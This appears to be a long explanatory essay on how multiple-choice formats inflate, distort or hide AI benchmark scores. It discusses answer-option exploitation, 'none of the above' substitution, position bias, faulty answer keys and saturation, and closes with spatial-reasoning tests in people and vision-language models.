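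Checking answers is not always easy, though. Chandak and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-7B each option separately on the hardest MATH problems and gave it credit only if it accepted the right one and rejected all the others. It scored about 50%, close to the 52% it scored when producing its own answers. It did much better when it saw all the options together. That suggests the model gained more from comparing the options than from testing each against the problem, although requiring every judgement to be right is also a strict standard.

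### Correcting a near miss

Suppose a model calculates 41.7 and the options are 12, 40, 95 and 300. If the correct answer is 40, the model can pick it and get full credit even though its own answer was wrong. Options can also prompt a model to try again. Chandak and colleagues found that models typically solve a multiple-choice question as if it had no options, and if their answer isn't listed, they rework the problem or go through the options one by one.

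Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, found that answer options also led newer models from wrong calculations to correct answers. They gave models 670 atmospheric science problems, both as multiple-choice questions with four options and as tasks that required writing a program to compute the answer. When the program's answer was far off, the model often reached the same wrong value in the multiple-choice version and then chose the nearest option. In some responses, the model even stated that its calculated value was not listed.

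This seems to explain only part of the gain. Raman and colleagues studied reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. They looked at questions these models got right with options and wrong without. In about 23% of these cases, the right option was the one closest to the model's own wrong answer. The share was much higher for some other models, reaching 86% for Gemma 3 12B.

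Picking the nearest option can also fail. The chemistry question with the "0" asks for the total change in entropy when a gas expands under certain conditions. Gemma 3 27B calculated 2.88 joules per kelvin for the gas but overlooked the surroundings, whose entropy falls by the same amount. It then chose the closest option, 3.2, instead of the correct answer, 0.

### When none of the options is right

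Researchers can prevent several of these effects by replacing the correct option with "none of the above". A model can then no longer recognise the right answer in the list, or switch to it after working out one that is close, and has to reject every other option.

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, replaced the correct answer with "none of the above" in MMLU questions and report that performance across 28 models dropped by 30 to 50%. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, fell from 90.1% to 60.3%. Scores changed little when "none of the above" replaced a distractor instead, so the option's presence alone didn't cause the drop. The drop was much smaller in mathematics, probably because a model can calculate the answer first and then detect that it is missing.

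Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made the same change to 68 medical questions, and a clinician confirmed that "none of the other answers" was now correct in each. All six models scored lower. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, lost 9 points and Llama 3.3 70B lost 38. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasoned its way to the answer would do equally well on both versions, so the losses suggest that the models were matching familiar patterns.

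That inference is too strong. People also do worse when "none of the above" is correct. In one study cited by Tam and colleagues, students' average score fell from 61% to 42% on such questions. Rejecting every option takes more confidence than picking the best one, and a question may still have a defensible option after the correct answer is removed. Tam and colleagues used GPT-4o to select suitable questions, and it agreed with human judgements on only 72% of a sample. The experiments do show that many correct answers depended on having the right answer among the options.

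Raman and colleagues put "none of the above" in place of the correct answer in a quarter of four-option questions and in place of a wrong one in the rest. When the question was hidden, reasoning models chose "none of the above" 56% of the time, apparently because they took it for the usual answer to a trick question. When the question was visible, models could use the option sensibly. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 chose it in 58% of the cases where it was right and 6% of those where it was wrong.

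The distractors also affect how hard it is to reject every option. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested specialised models that choose items from lists. The models correctly chose "none of the above" at least 93% of the time when the wrong options came from unrelated examples, but only 7 to 37% of the time when the options were the original distractors for cases from the European Court of Human Rights.

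### Reasoning before or after seeing the options

In their main experiment, Raman and colleagues varied when a model saw the options. In one version, the model received the question and options together, reasoned, and then chose. In another, it reasoned from the question alone and wrote its own answer. In a third, it reasoned from the question alone, then saw the options and had to choose a letter immediately.

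Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they could reason with the options in view than when they wrote their own answers. Nearly all the models still did better with options after a correction for guessing. But multiple choice remained a good proxy for free-text performance when models did all their reasoning before they saw the options. Benchmark makers can therefore keep the easy grading of multiple choice and avoid much of the score inflation by withholding the options until the model has finished reasoning.

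This remedy is hard to apply to reasoning models, because most of them start reasoning again when the options appear. Raman and colleagues could test it properly only on non-reasoning models and on the Qwen3 family, which lets users switch reasoning off.

The free-text grading was also strict. If the reference answer was 3.14 and a model wrote 3.1416, the grading program marked it wrong. Some of the 30 to 40 points may therefore come from strict grading rather than the answer options.

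Ran and colleagues dealt with this objection by accepting any computed answer within 20% of the reference. The gap remained large in the three newer models they tested in both formats. The last column below uses Raman and colleagues' formula.

| Model | With options | Computed answer | Points beyond guessing (E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.5% | 61.9% | 23 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1% | 53.0% | 15 |
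| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.1% | 45.8% | 29 |

Faulty reference answers account for part of the gap. Ran and colleagues found problems in 19 of the 67 templates behind the questions. Removing those templates narrowed the gap across six models from 20–39 points to 12–27, with the older correction for guessing. Having to write a working program could also have lowered the computed scores, but on a separate set of 436 problems, capable models did about equally well whether they wrote a program or answered in prose.

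The gap is smaller in some other fields. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested chatbots on news questions and found an average gap of 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 21 for the older and weaker GPT-4o mini, with no correction for guessing. The strongest models gained least from options, whereas Raman and colleagues found the widest raw gaps among the largest models. The type of question may explain the difference. A model that knows a news fact can state it without help, but even a strong model can make a mistake in a long calculation and catch it by checking the options.

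Scores without options can also vary widely within a single field. In *MRI-Eval* (2026), a benchmark on magnetic resonance imaging, leading models answered 58 to 61% of the questions correctly without seeing the options. They scored above 92% on basic principles of how tissues appear in a scan, but no model reached 30% on how to operate one manufacturer's scanners, which was much worse than the multiple-choice results would suggest.

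### Grading answers without options

To grade free responses automatically, Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching, in which one model answers the question without seeing any options and a second judges whether the response means the same as a reference answer. The second model only has to recognise, for example, that "half a metre" and "50 cm" are the same length, so it doesn't need to be able to solve the problem.

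They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the hardest MATH problems, where a program can check which free responses are correct. They measured agreement with Scott's π, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Method | Agreement with true grading (π) |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3 1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 judging without a reference answer | 0.72 |
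| Model judges each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

This comparison puts multiple choice at a disadvantage because its results come from a separate attempt, while answer matching regrades the same responses that the program graded. A model may solve a problem once and fail it the next time. But this variation should produce errors in both directions, and in 85% of the disagreements, multiple choice gave credit for a problem that the model got wrong in free response.

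Changing the format also changed how models ranked against each other. Chandak and colleagues ranked 17 models on MMLU-Pro and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up when models had to write their own answers. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, as did WizardLM 2 on GPQA Diamond. Some of the smaller shifts could be chance, since the GPQA ranking uses only 126 questions.

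These changes are surprising because Chandak and colleagues kept only questions with a single clear answer, and students usually rank in much the same order in both formats on such questions. Differences in training may explain the changes. They suggest that companies tune models such as GPT-4o mini for conversation, while some developers of freely downloadable models pay more attention to multiple-choice benchmarks.

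Answer matching also has limits. Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of the questions they considered, including many in law, history and psychology, because the wording depended on the options or several answers were correct. The method is also unsuitable for tasks such as translation or writing a program, where good answers can differ widely. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could fool the grader by giving a vague response or listing several answers.

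## When does a multiple-choice test hide what an AI system can do?

Giving a model answer options usually raises its score, but a model that knows the answer can still lose marks because of the multiple-choice format. Once several strong models score near 100%, the test can no longer show how they differ.

### Favouring a letter

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each one, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Many early benchmarks used these probabilities instead of a written answer. The testing software compared the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token and took the most probable letter as the model's choice.

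Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, found that a model's choice of answer depended heavily on the position of the correct one. In one experiment, they moved the correct answer to the same position in every MMLU question. Llama 30B, an early model from Meta, scored 53.1% with the original order, 68.2% when every correct answer was A, and 41.2% when every correct answer was D. With every correct answer at A, it beat GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had led by 14 points on the original test.

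Zheng and colleagues tested whether models are biased towards an option's letter or its position by shuffling the labels, so that B might stand beside the first option. GPT-3.5 Turbo's bias hardly changed. When they removed the labels and asked for the text of the answer, most of its bias disappeared, which suggests that the letters caused it. But the model's accuracy changed by less than a point, so the bias had hidden little of its ability. Some other models were still biased towards certain positions in the list.

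*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between each model's scores at its best and worst answer positions. All the models ran with long reasoning mode off, but in the last three columns the prompt told them to think step by step.

| Model | English, immediate answer | English, step by step | Chinese, step by step | Arabic, step by step |
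|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 |

The bias still affects some 2026 models when they answer immediately, and some large models when they work in languages other than English. Li and colleagues describe models that reason at length as nearly immune to it, but they tested only two DeepSeek models on multiple-choice questions.

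*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) supports them with a wider range of reasoning models. Ku shuffled the options in 1,037 questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The accuracy of the five strongest models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, changed by at most 0.3 points. Two small models switched between right and wrong on 25 to 30% of the questions, but equally often in each direction, so their totals barely changed.

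Letter bias is construct-irrelevant variance, because the points a model gains or loses depend on where the test maker happened to put the key.

### Misreading the answer

The most probable letter may also differ from the answer a model would write. A model might begin with "Sure" or decline to answer, and the software would still pick the most probable of the four letters. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that this method heavily misrepresented the written answers of models trained to follow instructions, especially on sensitive topics, where they often refuse to answer. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that written answers changed less than the most probable letters did when researchers reordered the options or added typing errors.

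Most current tests let the model write a response and then use a program to search it for a letter, but the program can miss a correct answer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives no points on GPQA Diamond unless the response contains "Answer:" followed by the letter. It warns that badly formatted answers can push a model's score below blind guessing. Vals AI, a company that tests models, publishes a ranking called *GPQA Diamond*, where the program looks for phrases such as "answer is (C)" and a model that leaves out the brackets gets no points. Mistral Medium 3.5 scores 34.9% in that ranking, below the older Mistral Small 3.1 at 44.2%. Missed answers could explain this odd result, although Vals AI gives no cause.

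In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) compared several methods of extracting a model's answer from its response with the judgement of human readers. They found that common methods often understate what models can do. They also found that strict formatting instructions make the answer letter easier to find but can interfere with the model's reasoning. The models they tested had only 1 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones probably follow formatting instructions more reliably.

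An answer that the scoring software can't read can only lower a score, so on a science test it is what Messick calls construct-irrelevant difficulty, meaning difficulty unrelated to the ability being tested. The difficulty would be relevant if that ability included producing output that other software can read, as it does for many agents.

### Faulty questions

A wrong key takes marks from the models that know the answer. Suppose that a share f of the questions in a four-option test have the wrong key. If a model knows the right answer to a share p of all the questions and spreads its mistakes evenly over the wrong options, it can expect to score

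(1 − f)p + f(1 − p)/3

Errors in a test's answer key lower the scores of better models more. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect model scores 95%, a model that should score 60% scores 57.7%, and a model that guesses blindly still scores 25%.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, used this pattern to find bad questions. A single total score makes sense only if the questions measure roughly one ability. In that case, models that do well on the rest of the test should tend to get any given question right. If strong models fail a question and weak ones pass it, something may be wrong with the answer key or the wording. Truong and colleagues calculated how each question correlated with the others across 40 to 91 models, and experts then examined the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks.

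In the worst benchmark, 84% of the 50 questions that researchers had singled out as suspicious had real flaws. Because of that selection, the figure is a poor guide to how many flawed questions a whole benchmark contains. A question can also look suspicious because it measures a different ability from the others.

Some of the flaws were specific to multiple choice. Cutting some of MMLU's chemistry questions from five options to four removed the correct one. A Thai exam question asked how many nouns a passage contained. The answer was seven, but the scanning software had misread that Thai numeral as a three, which left no correct option. According to one answer key in MMLU's clinical section, lactate in the blood falls during intense exercise, when it actually rises. Other flaws raised scores. In most of the MMLU subjects that Truong and colleagues checked, "all of the above" was usually correct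 when it appeared, and many models tended to choose it.

The largest change in ranking was on GSM8K, a free-response test of school mathematics, where DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place after corrections. Most of the faults in a sample of that benchmark were in the grading, which could accept "$7" but reject "$7.00". Multiple-choice tests avoid this problem because the model only has to give a letter.

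Bad keys and missing options are also construct-irrelevant, and a benchmark's makers can fix them without changing what the test covers.

### Restricted working conditions

Many models do better when they can write out long working before they answer. Vals AI's ranking includes several models with reasoning mode on and off. On GPQA Diamond, Grok 4 Fast scored 85.4% with reasoning and 62.1% without it, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 85.9% and 79.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse with reasoning on, scoring 76.5% against 81.6%, but it used about the same number of tokens in both modes, so it was not really answering quickly with reasoning off.

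The effect was smaller on the LSAT questions because the models were already close to full marks. Ku found that without reasoning, GPT-5 fell from 98.8% to 95.5%, making nearly four times as many mistakes, and Claude Opus 4 fell from 97.9% to 95.4%. Almost all of Claude Opus 4's drop came from logical reasoning questions rather than reading comprehension.

Tools such as a web search or a program for calculations may matter less on questions like these. In the GPQA study, skilled people from other fields could use the web and still answered only 34% of the full question set correctly. Writing a program also gave capable models little advantage in Ran and colleagues' environmental science study. A ban on tools should lower scores more when a question depends on recent facts or on calculations too long to do reliably in text.

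A standard multiple-choice test also doesn't let a model ask for clarification. Truong and colleagues found medical questions in MMLU that referred to a missing photograph or chart. A doctor would ask to see it, but a model that did so would score zero, while one that guessed would be right about a quarter of the time.

Whether these restrictions are faults depends on what people take the score to measure. A closed-book test fairly measures what a model can do unaided. But people often read the same score as a measure of how useful an assistant is, and an assistant can usually search, run code and ask its user questions. The test underrepresents that usefulness because it leaves out skills the assistant would use in ordinary work.

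### The ceiling

Even a test with a perfect answer key and generous conditions stops being informative when it is too easy. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest that seems attainable.

GPQA Diamond now meets this description. In Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a ranking by another testing company, GPT-6 Astra leads with 96.3% and Gemini 3.8 Flash has 95.3%. Experts with doctorates in the relevant fields averaged 65% on the full GPQA set, which includes the Diamond questions. Vals AI measured Gemini 3.8 Flash at 94.4%. That is 0.9 points below Artificial Analysis' score for the same model, a difference almost as large as the 1-point gap between the two models in Artificial Analysis' ranking.

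The test has only 198 questions, so by the usual formula, two scores near 93% must differ by about five points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The top 24 models in Vals AI's ranking are all within that margin of the leader. Comparing their answers question by question would be more precise, but Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because it is saturated.

Flaws in the test may account for some of the remaining errors. According to LabIndex, a website that tracks benchmarks, Epoch AI estimates that 5 to 10% of the questions are invalid, which would put the practical maximum at about 95%. GPT-6 Astra scored slightly above that, missing only about seven questions, so either fewer questions are unanswerable than the estimate implies or the model sometimes gave the answer marked correct on a question whose answer key is doubtful.

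MMLU-Pro has 12,000 questions, which makes its scores much more precise, but the top models' scores are still too close to tell the models apart. The three highest in Artificial Analysis' *MMLU-Pro Benchmark* are 89.8%, 89.5% and 89.5%. All three come from models released in late 2025, so the ranking offers little help in comparing current models.

A model with a perfect score is not necessarily the best one. Kimi K2 Thinking answered all 77 questions correctly on the LSAT that Ku used as his main test. GPT-5 missed one, which still converts to the maximum score of 180. But on the larger set of 1,037 questions, GPT-5 scored 98.8% and Kimi 97.2%.

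To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues divide the score gap between the first and fifth models by its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. They convert this ratio, R, into an index, exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap shrinks. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 text benchmarks. That count depends partly on their cautious estimate of the standard error, which they calculate for GPQA as if it had about 14 questions instead of 198. With Vals AI's scores, their method gives GPQA an index of 0.97, or "very high". The ordinary standard error would give 0.64, which they would label "moderate".

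They also found that answer format had little effect on saturation. Free-response and interactive tests reach a ceiling too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard free-response mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles.

When people read a test score as a measure of general scientific ability, a ceiling is a form of construct underrepresentation, because the test leaves out the harder part of that ability. GPT-6 Astra, the leader on GPQA Diamond, had already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics when OpenAI announced the model. A GPQA score of 96% would not show whether a system could do such work.

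Harder multiple-choice questions would give scores room to rise again, but the question writers would still need to know the answers. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes a test without this limit, made up of mathematics problems that people have tried and failed to solve but whose solutions a program can check.

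## What do multiple-choice tests of spatial reasoning miss?

Psychologists have used multiple-choice tests of spatial reasoning for about half a century and know a good deal about how people use the answer options. Their best-known tests involve mental rotation, or imagining how an object would look if it turned. Several benchmarks for vision-language models borrow the same tasks, so the human evidence is a useful place to start.

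### How people solve rotation tests

Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler introduced the classic spatial reasoning task in 1971. People look at two drawings of figures built from cubes and decide whether they show the same object from different angles or an object and its mirror image. *Investigating sex differences, cognitive effort, strategy, and performance* reports that people take longer and make more mistakes as the angle between the figures increases. This is what one would expect if they were turning an image in their minds. Most of the evidence for that comes from the response times, because an answer of "same" or "different" shows very little about how someone reached it.

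In 1978, Steven Vandenberg and Allan Kuse published a version of the mental rotation task that psychologists could give to groups on paper. Each item shows a target figure and four alternatives, two of which match it. People have three minutes for ten items and get credit only if they mark both matches. There are six ways to pick two figures out of four, so a blind guesser gets about one item in six right.

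This test differs from Shepard and Metzler's in its wrong alternatives. Half of them are mirror images of the target, but the rest have a different structure. In one item, the two end arms of the target are parallel, while those of the wrong alternatives are at right angles. Anyone who notices this can rule out the wrong figures without mentally rotating any of them.

In *Ability and sex differences in spatial thinking*, Hegarty (2017) asked 47 students to think aloud while solving ten of these items with no time limit. They described mentally rotating the figures on about three-quarters of the items, but they usually used other strategies too. Some counted the cubes in each arm, some described the turns in words ("three going down, four going left"), and a few imagined walking around the object. Thirteen students said they had used the overall shape of a figure to eliminate answer choices.

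The students who reported eliminating by shape tended to score higher (r = 0.37 with the total score). Those who rotated on more of the items did not score significantly higher than those who rotated on fewer. Nearly everyone used rotation, though, which left little variation to correlate with scores, so this doesn't show that rotation is useless. Elimination can't explain most of the scores, because students solved on average 6.3 of the items with structurally different alternatives and 5.8 of those with mirror images, a difference that could be chance. Hegarty concludes that the test measures rotation together with the ability to discover an efficient strategy. Shiina's *What Spatial Tests Measure* reviews studies that used eye tracking, think-aloud reports and software logs, and likewise finds that people with the same total score may have solved the items in different ways.

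Spotting that two arms are parallel doesn't involve mental rotation, so it is a source of construct-irrelevant easiness in a test of that ability. But it is still good spatial reasoning, and an engineer would do well to check a part this way before trying to fit it.

Answer options can change what a test measures, as well as offer a shortcut. *Manipulate Me* compared two versions of a cube task with the same stems, one with distractors and one without. People solved an average of 46% of the items with distractors and 27% without. Scores correlated with a broad intelligence test at 0.57 for the version without distractors and 0.17 for the version with them. This difference is much larger than the one Bridgeman found with GRE mathematics questions.

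The low correlation may arise partly because distractors make the test worse at separating strong examinees from weak ones, as well as because the two versions measure different abilities. Without distractors, the share of people who solved an item ranged from 2% to 95%. With them, it ranged only from 37% to 63%. The options made the hardest items much easier, as one would expect from guessing and elimination, but they made at least one item that nearly everyone could solve without them much harder. Both changes moved the items towards medium difficulty, which makes examinees harder to tell apart.

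### Does the format favour one group?

Men score higher than women on average on the Vandenberg–Kuse test. *Cognitive Sex/Gender Differences and the Beliefs in Own Spatial Abilities* cites meta-analyses that put the gap at 0.56 to 0.73 standard deviations, one of the largest sex differences in cognitive psychology. But the gap is small or absent on the Shepard–Metzler task, according to *The influence of the design of mental rotation trials on performance* (Jost and Jansen, 2023). If both tests measured only the ability to rotate objects mentally, the gap should appear in both.

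The design of the paper test may therefore produce part of the gap, and researchers have examined the time limit, the kind of wrong alternatives and the way people respond. Cherney and Rendell (2010), in *Sex Differences in Effects of Testing Medium and Response Format*, added an open-ended part to a visuospatial task. Scores fell, but men still did better than women until the analysis adjusted for people's earlier spatial experience, so the format explains at most part of the gap.

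Other results count against the idea that the format explains the gap between men and women. *Gender Differences in the Mental Rotations Test (MRT)* describes an experiment in which about 300 people took the Vandenberg–Kuse test without a time limit. Some of them used a template that turned each item into a series of two-way choices, but this did not change the gap. In an online experiment by Jost and Jansen, 838 people chose from either two or eight alternatives. People did worse with more alternatives, but men and women did not differ meaningfully in any version, so there was no gap for the format to explain. The participants were 43 years old on average, much older than the students in most of this research.

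The number of options seems to change how well people do, but its effect on the gap between men and women remains unproved. Even so, the two classic tests disagree, which is a reason not to treat a group's score on one of them as its level of "spatial ability".

### The same photographs with and without options

Researchers have only recently begun to make this kind of comparison with AI. The largest is *SPATIALAB* (Wasi, Faisal and colleagues, 2026), which uses 1,400 questions about cluttered, real-world images. The questions cover relative position, depth and hidden objects, orientation, size, navigation and three-dimensional geometry. Each comes in a version with four answer options and a version with none.

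Without answer options, people's scores fell from 87.57% to 64.93%, and those of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini fell from 54.29% to 40.93%. If GPT-5-mini had guessed at random on the questions it couldn't answer without options, it would have scored about 40.93 + 59.07/4 = 55.70% with them, slightly more than it did. The same calculation for people gives 64.93 + 35.07/4 = 73.70%, almost 14 points below their actual score.

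The table below extends the calculation to some of the other models. The last column is Raman and colleagues' measure of exploitation, in percentage points.

| | Without options | Expected if guessing the rest | With options | Gain beyond guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64.9% | 73.7% | 87.6% | +13.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.9% | 55.7% | 54.3% | −1.4 |
| o4-mini | 37.9% | 53.4% | 53.2% | −0.2 |
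| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.9% | 48.2% | 48.3% | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 24.0% | 43.0% | 50.4% | +7.4 |
| InternVL3.5-72B | 23.4% | 42.5% | 54.9% | +12.4 |

Wasi and colleagues report an average drop of 23 points and conclude that multiple choice alone can overestimate practical spatial ability. The raw scores are too high, but mostly because models can guess. A model that can answer 22% of the questions unaided gains 19.5 points by guessing on the rest. For GPT-5-mini, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, guessing can account for the whole drop.

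GPT-5-mini's results varied by type of question, though, which can't be seen from its total. On questions about size and scale, it scored 42.5% without options and 44.8% with them, when guessing should have raised its score to about 57%. That 12-point shortfall, on 252 questions, is probably not due to chance. On orientation, it scored about 8 points higher than guessing would predict, but that could be luck. o4-mini's score on size and scale fell from 44.1% to 40.9% when it saw the options. This looks like the negative cueing that Schuwirth and colleagues found in doctors. Wasi and colleagues attribute such cases to badly designed distractors.

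People's extra 14 points are harder to explain. They gained 11 to 16 points beyond what guessing would add in each of the six categories, so one batch of odd questions can't explain the gain. The options may have shown people what kind of answer was wanted, as with the medical exam questions that became ambiguous without them. Someone who says a lamp is "near the window" may also know that it is to the left of the window and behind the sofa, and would choose that option if it were listed.

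Grading errors may also account for some of the 14 points. A model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether free responses were correct. In a check against human graders, it agreed with the majority on 88% of answers. If it was equally unreliable on people's answers, its errors could account for much of the 14 points if most of them were correct answers marked wrong, but very little if they went in both directions. The overall agreement rate doesn't show how many errors were of each kind.

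Removing the options also narrowed the gap between people and models. People led GPT-5-mini by 33 points with options and by 24 without them. If the free-response scores are accurate, multiple choice exaggerated the human lead, even though it raised the model's score.

The models' ranking changed too. InternVL3.5-72B, a freely downloadable model, had the highest multiple-choice score, but more than a dozen others beat it when the models had to write their own answers. GPT-5-mini was close behind on multiple choice and came first on written answers. A buyer who wanted a system to describe where things are in a room would choose differently depending on which ranking they saw.

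A training experiment suggests one way such a reversal could happen. Wasi and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on 40% of their questions and tested it on the rest. Its multiple-choice score rose by 11 points and its free-response score by only 1. On questions about size and scale, it gained 17 points with options and lost 4 without them. The model seems to have become better at choosing among options rather than at spatial reasoning, much as Frederiksen feared pupils would. But its starting scores in this experiment, 25.6% with options and 34.4% without, are very different from the same model's 41.4% and 12.9% in the main results. Until someone explains this discrepancy, the experiment is only weak evidence that training has this effect.

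All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably score higher. But nobody could tell from a higher score alone how much the answer options helped them.

### Counting cubes and colours

Question formats are easier to compare when the answer to a spatial question is a number, because nobody has to judge the wording. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2025) wrote programs to generate most of the 1,180 problems in *SpatialViz-Bench*, which are about rotating, folding, slicing and moving objects. In one task, the model has to work out how many cubes are in a stack shown from two or three sides. They gave five models the 120 cube-counting problems, once with four options and once as fill-in-the-blank questions. The percentages below are averages over three levels of difficulty.

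| Model | With options | Fill in the blank | Expected if guessing the rest | Points beyond guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.0% | 40.8% | 55.6% | −1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 41.7% | 20.8% | 40.6% | +1 |
| o1 | 40.8% | 17.7% | 38.3% | +3 |
| GPT-4o | 40.8% | 8.3% | 31.3% | +10 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 36.7% | 5.8% | 29.4% | +7 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to clues in the options and to the opportunity to correct a near miss. These may well explain some of GPT-4o's gain, but blind guessing is again enough to explain the gains of the three models at the top of the table. With only 120 problems, even a difference of 7 points could be due to chance.

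The answer options made the models look closer in ability than they were. o1 and GPT-4o tied at 40.8% when they could choose from options. When they had to supply the number themselves, o1 was right about twice as often as GPT-4o, although both did badly. Guessing narrows the gap between two models, even if it gives neither an unfair advantage, because the weaker model has more questions to guess at.

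A harder counting task shows how much a multiple-choice version can leave out. In October 2026, researchers published tests based on computer-generated objects, each made of 10 to 15 coloured cubes and shown from two opposite sides. One task was to report the exact number of cubes of every colour. Thirty volunteers saw one object each, and 28 of them (93.3%) got every number right. The researchers also tested 16 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the best scored 7.2%.

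Part of this difference could come from strict scoring, since one wrong count makes the whole answer wrong. A model that counted each colour correctly nine times out of ten would get all eight right for only 43% of objects with eight colours. But the 12 freely downloadable models also got only about a third of the individual counts right for colours that were present in the object. Asking about one colour at a time hardly helped.

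The same task could be written as a multiple-choice item with four complete lists of colours and numbers. A model that could count only the red cubes would pick the right list whenever the other three had a different number of reds, and it would get full credit for knowing the whole object. A question writer could make this harder by changing just one colour in each wrong list, but the model would still need to check only the places where the lists differ, which it could find by comparing the options.

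A model that gets the exact answer can't necessarily use it, either. The researchers trained one model, Qwen3.5-27B, on 800 examples of the counting task, and its score rose from 3.0% to 68.6%. They then asked it which colours were most common in each object, which can be read off the correct counts. It scored 35.0% from the pictures and 74.2% when given its own counts as text. So a free-response test of counting also covers only part of spatial reasoning, and a high score on it would have been a misleading guide to how well the model could answer related questions.

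### Taking the picture away

If a model can answer a question about a picture without seeing the picture, its answer is poor evidence of spatial reasoning. Researchers can check for this by removing the image, just as they hide the question in a choices-only test. Wang and colleagues gave their problems to a text-only version of Qwen2.5. It scored 25.9%, compared with 25.1% for random answers, so the wording of the questions barely helped it answer them.

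This check can't show whether picture options give away the answer. In 818 of the 1,180 problems, the options are pictures, which the text-only model didn't see. A model that sees all four drawings may notice that one differs from the others in a way that suggests the answer. To test this, researchers would have to keep the four drawings and remove only the object that the question is about.

In the tests with coloured cubes, some scores held up even when the models saw no images. Asked how many floors of an object were visible, three models answered 3 every time and were right for 43% of the objects. They also gave the same answer every time when asked whether cubes of the same colour touched, and got 51%. The first result shows that a number can be easy to guess even without a list of options if the same number is correct often enough, much as a multiple-choice test is easy to guess if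 most of the correct answers are C.

The same researchers also built a deliberately flawed multiple-choice test to see how much the layout of the options could affect scores. Models had to say how many cubes an object contained, and the correct number was always the third of five options. The 12 freely downloadable models scored 39 points higher on average than they did with free response. Blind guessing among five options can add at most 20 points, so it can't explain the whole increase. One model, Gemma 4 31B, scored 100% without images by choosing the third option every time.

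This fixed layout was a control and doesn't reflect ordinary practice. In their regular tasks, the researchers shuffled the options, and a model that always picked the same position would have scored no more than 37% on two of the tasks and 51% on the third. The 39-point rise doesn't measure how inflated a typical benchmark is, but it shows that a large gain in a "spatial" score can come from something unrelated to spatial reasoning.

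Shuffling the options might not have fixed the flaw completely, because the correct number was also the middle of the five in size. Question writers often create wrong answers by going a little above and a little below the right one, so a model that prefers the middle value would benefit whatever order the options were in. A careful test maker would also make the correct number the smallest or largest in some items.

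Some tests of spatial reasoning use only words. SimpleBench is a set of everyday puzzles covering space and time, social situations and trick questions. Epoch AI counts 213 of them, all multiple-choice. The SimpleBench team now publishes separate leaderboards for multiple-choice and open-ended answers, which is sensible because a list of options can give away the trick in a question. Suppose someone turns over a cup with a marble in it on a table, then puts the cup in a cupboard. A model that would have said the marble is in the cupboard may change its answer if "on the table" is among the options. Listing "in the cupboard" may also make the model more likely to choose it.

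On the multiple-choice version, models have caught up with people quickly. When the benchmark was new, the best model, o1-preview, scored 41.7%, against an average of 83.7% for nine people. Claude Fable later scored 81.9%, and the team has since crossed out its claim that people beat every model. With only nine people in the baseline, a two-point lead means little. It is also unclear how much of the improvement is spatial, because the headline score combines spatial puzzles with puzzles about social behavior. And because the puzzles describe in words where everything is, a model can do well on all of them without being able to locate an object in a photograph.

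### Drawing, building and finding a way

Even a spatial test with perfect options and no clues would miss a good deal, including some kinds of spatial reasoning. *How Can We Best Assess Spatial Skills* reports that, in interviews with people who work on such tests, mental rotation tests came up twice as often as tests of perspective taking, the next most common kind. Rotation tests are short, easy to give and already familiar to other researchers. But nearly all the usual tests involve objects that keep their shape, while a geologist also has to picture layers of rock as they bend, fold and shear.

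SpatialViz-Bench covers some of this with questions on paper folding and cube nets. Question writers could fill other such gaps by adding multiple-choice questions about bent layers or knotted ropes.

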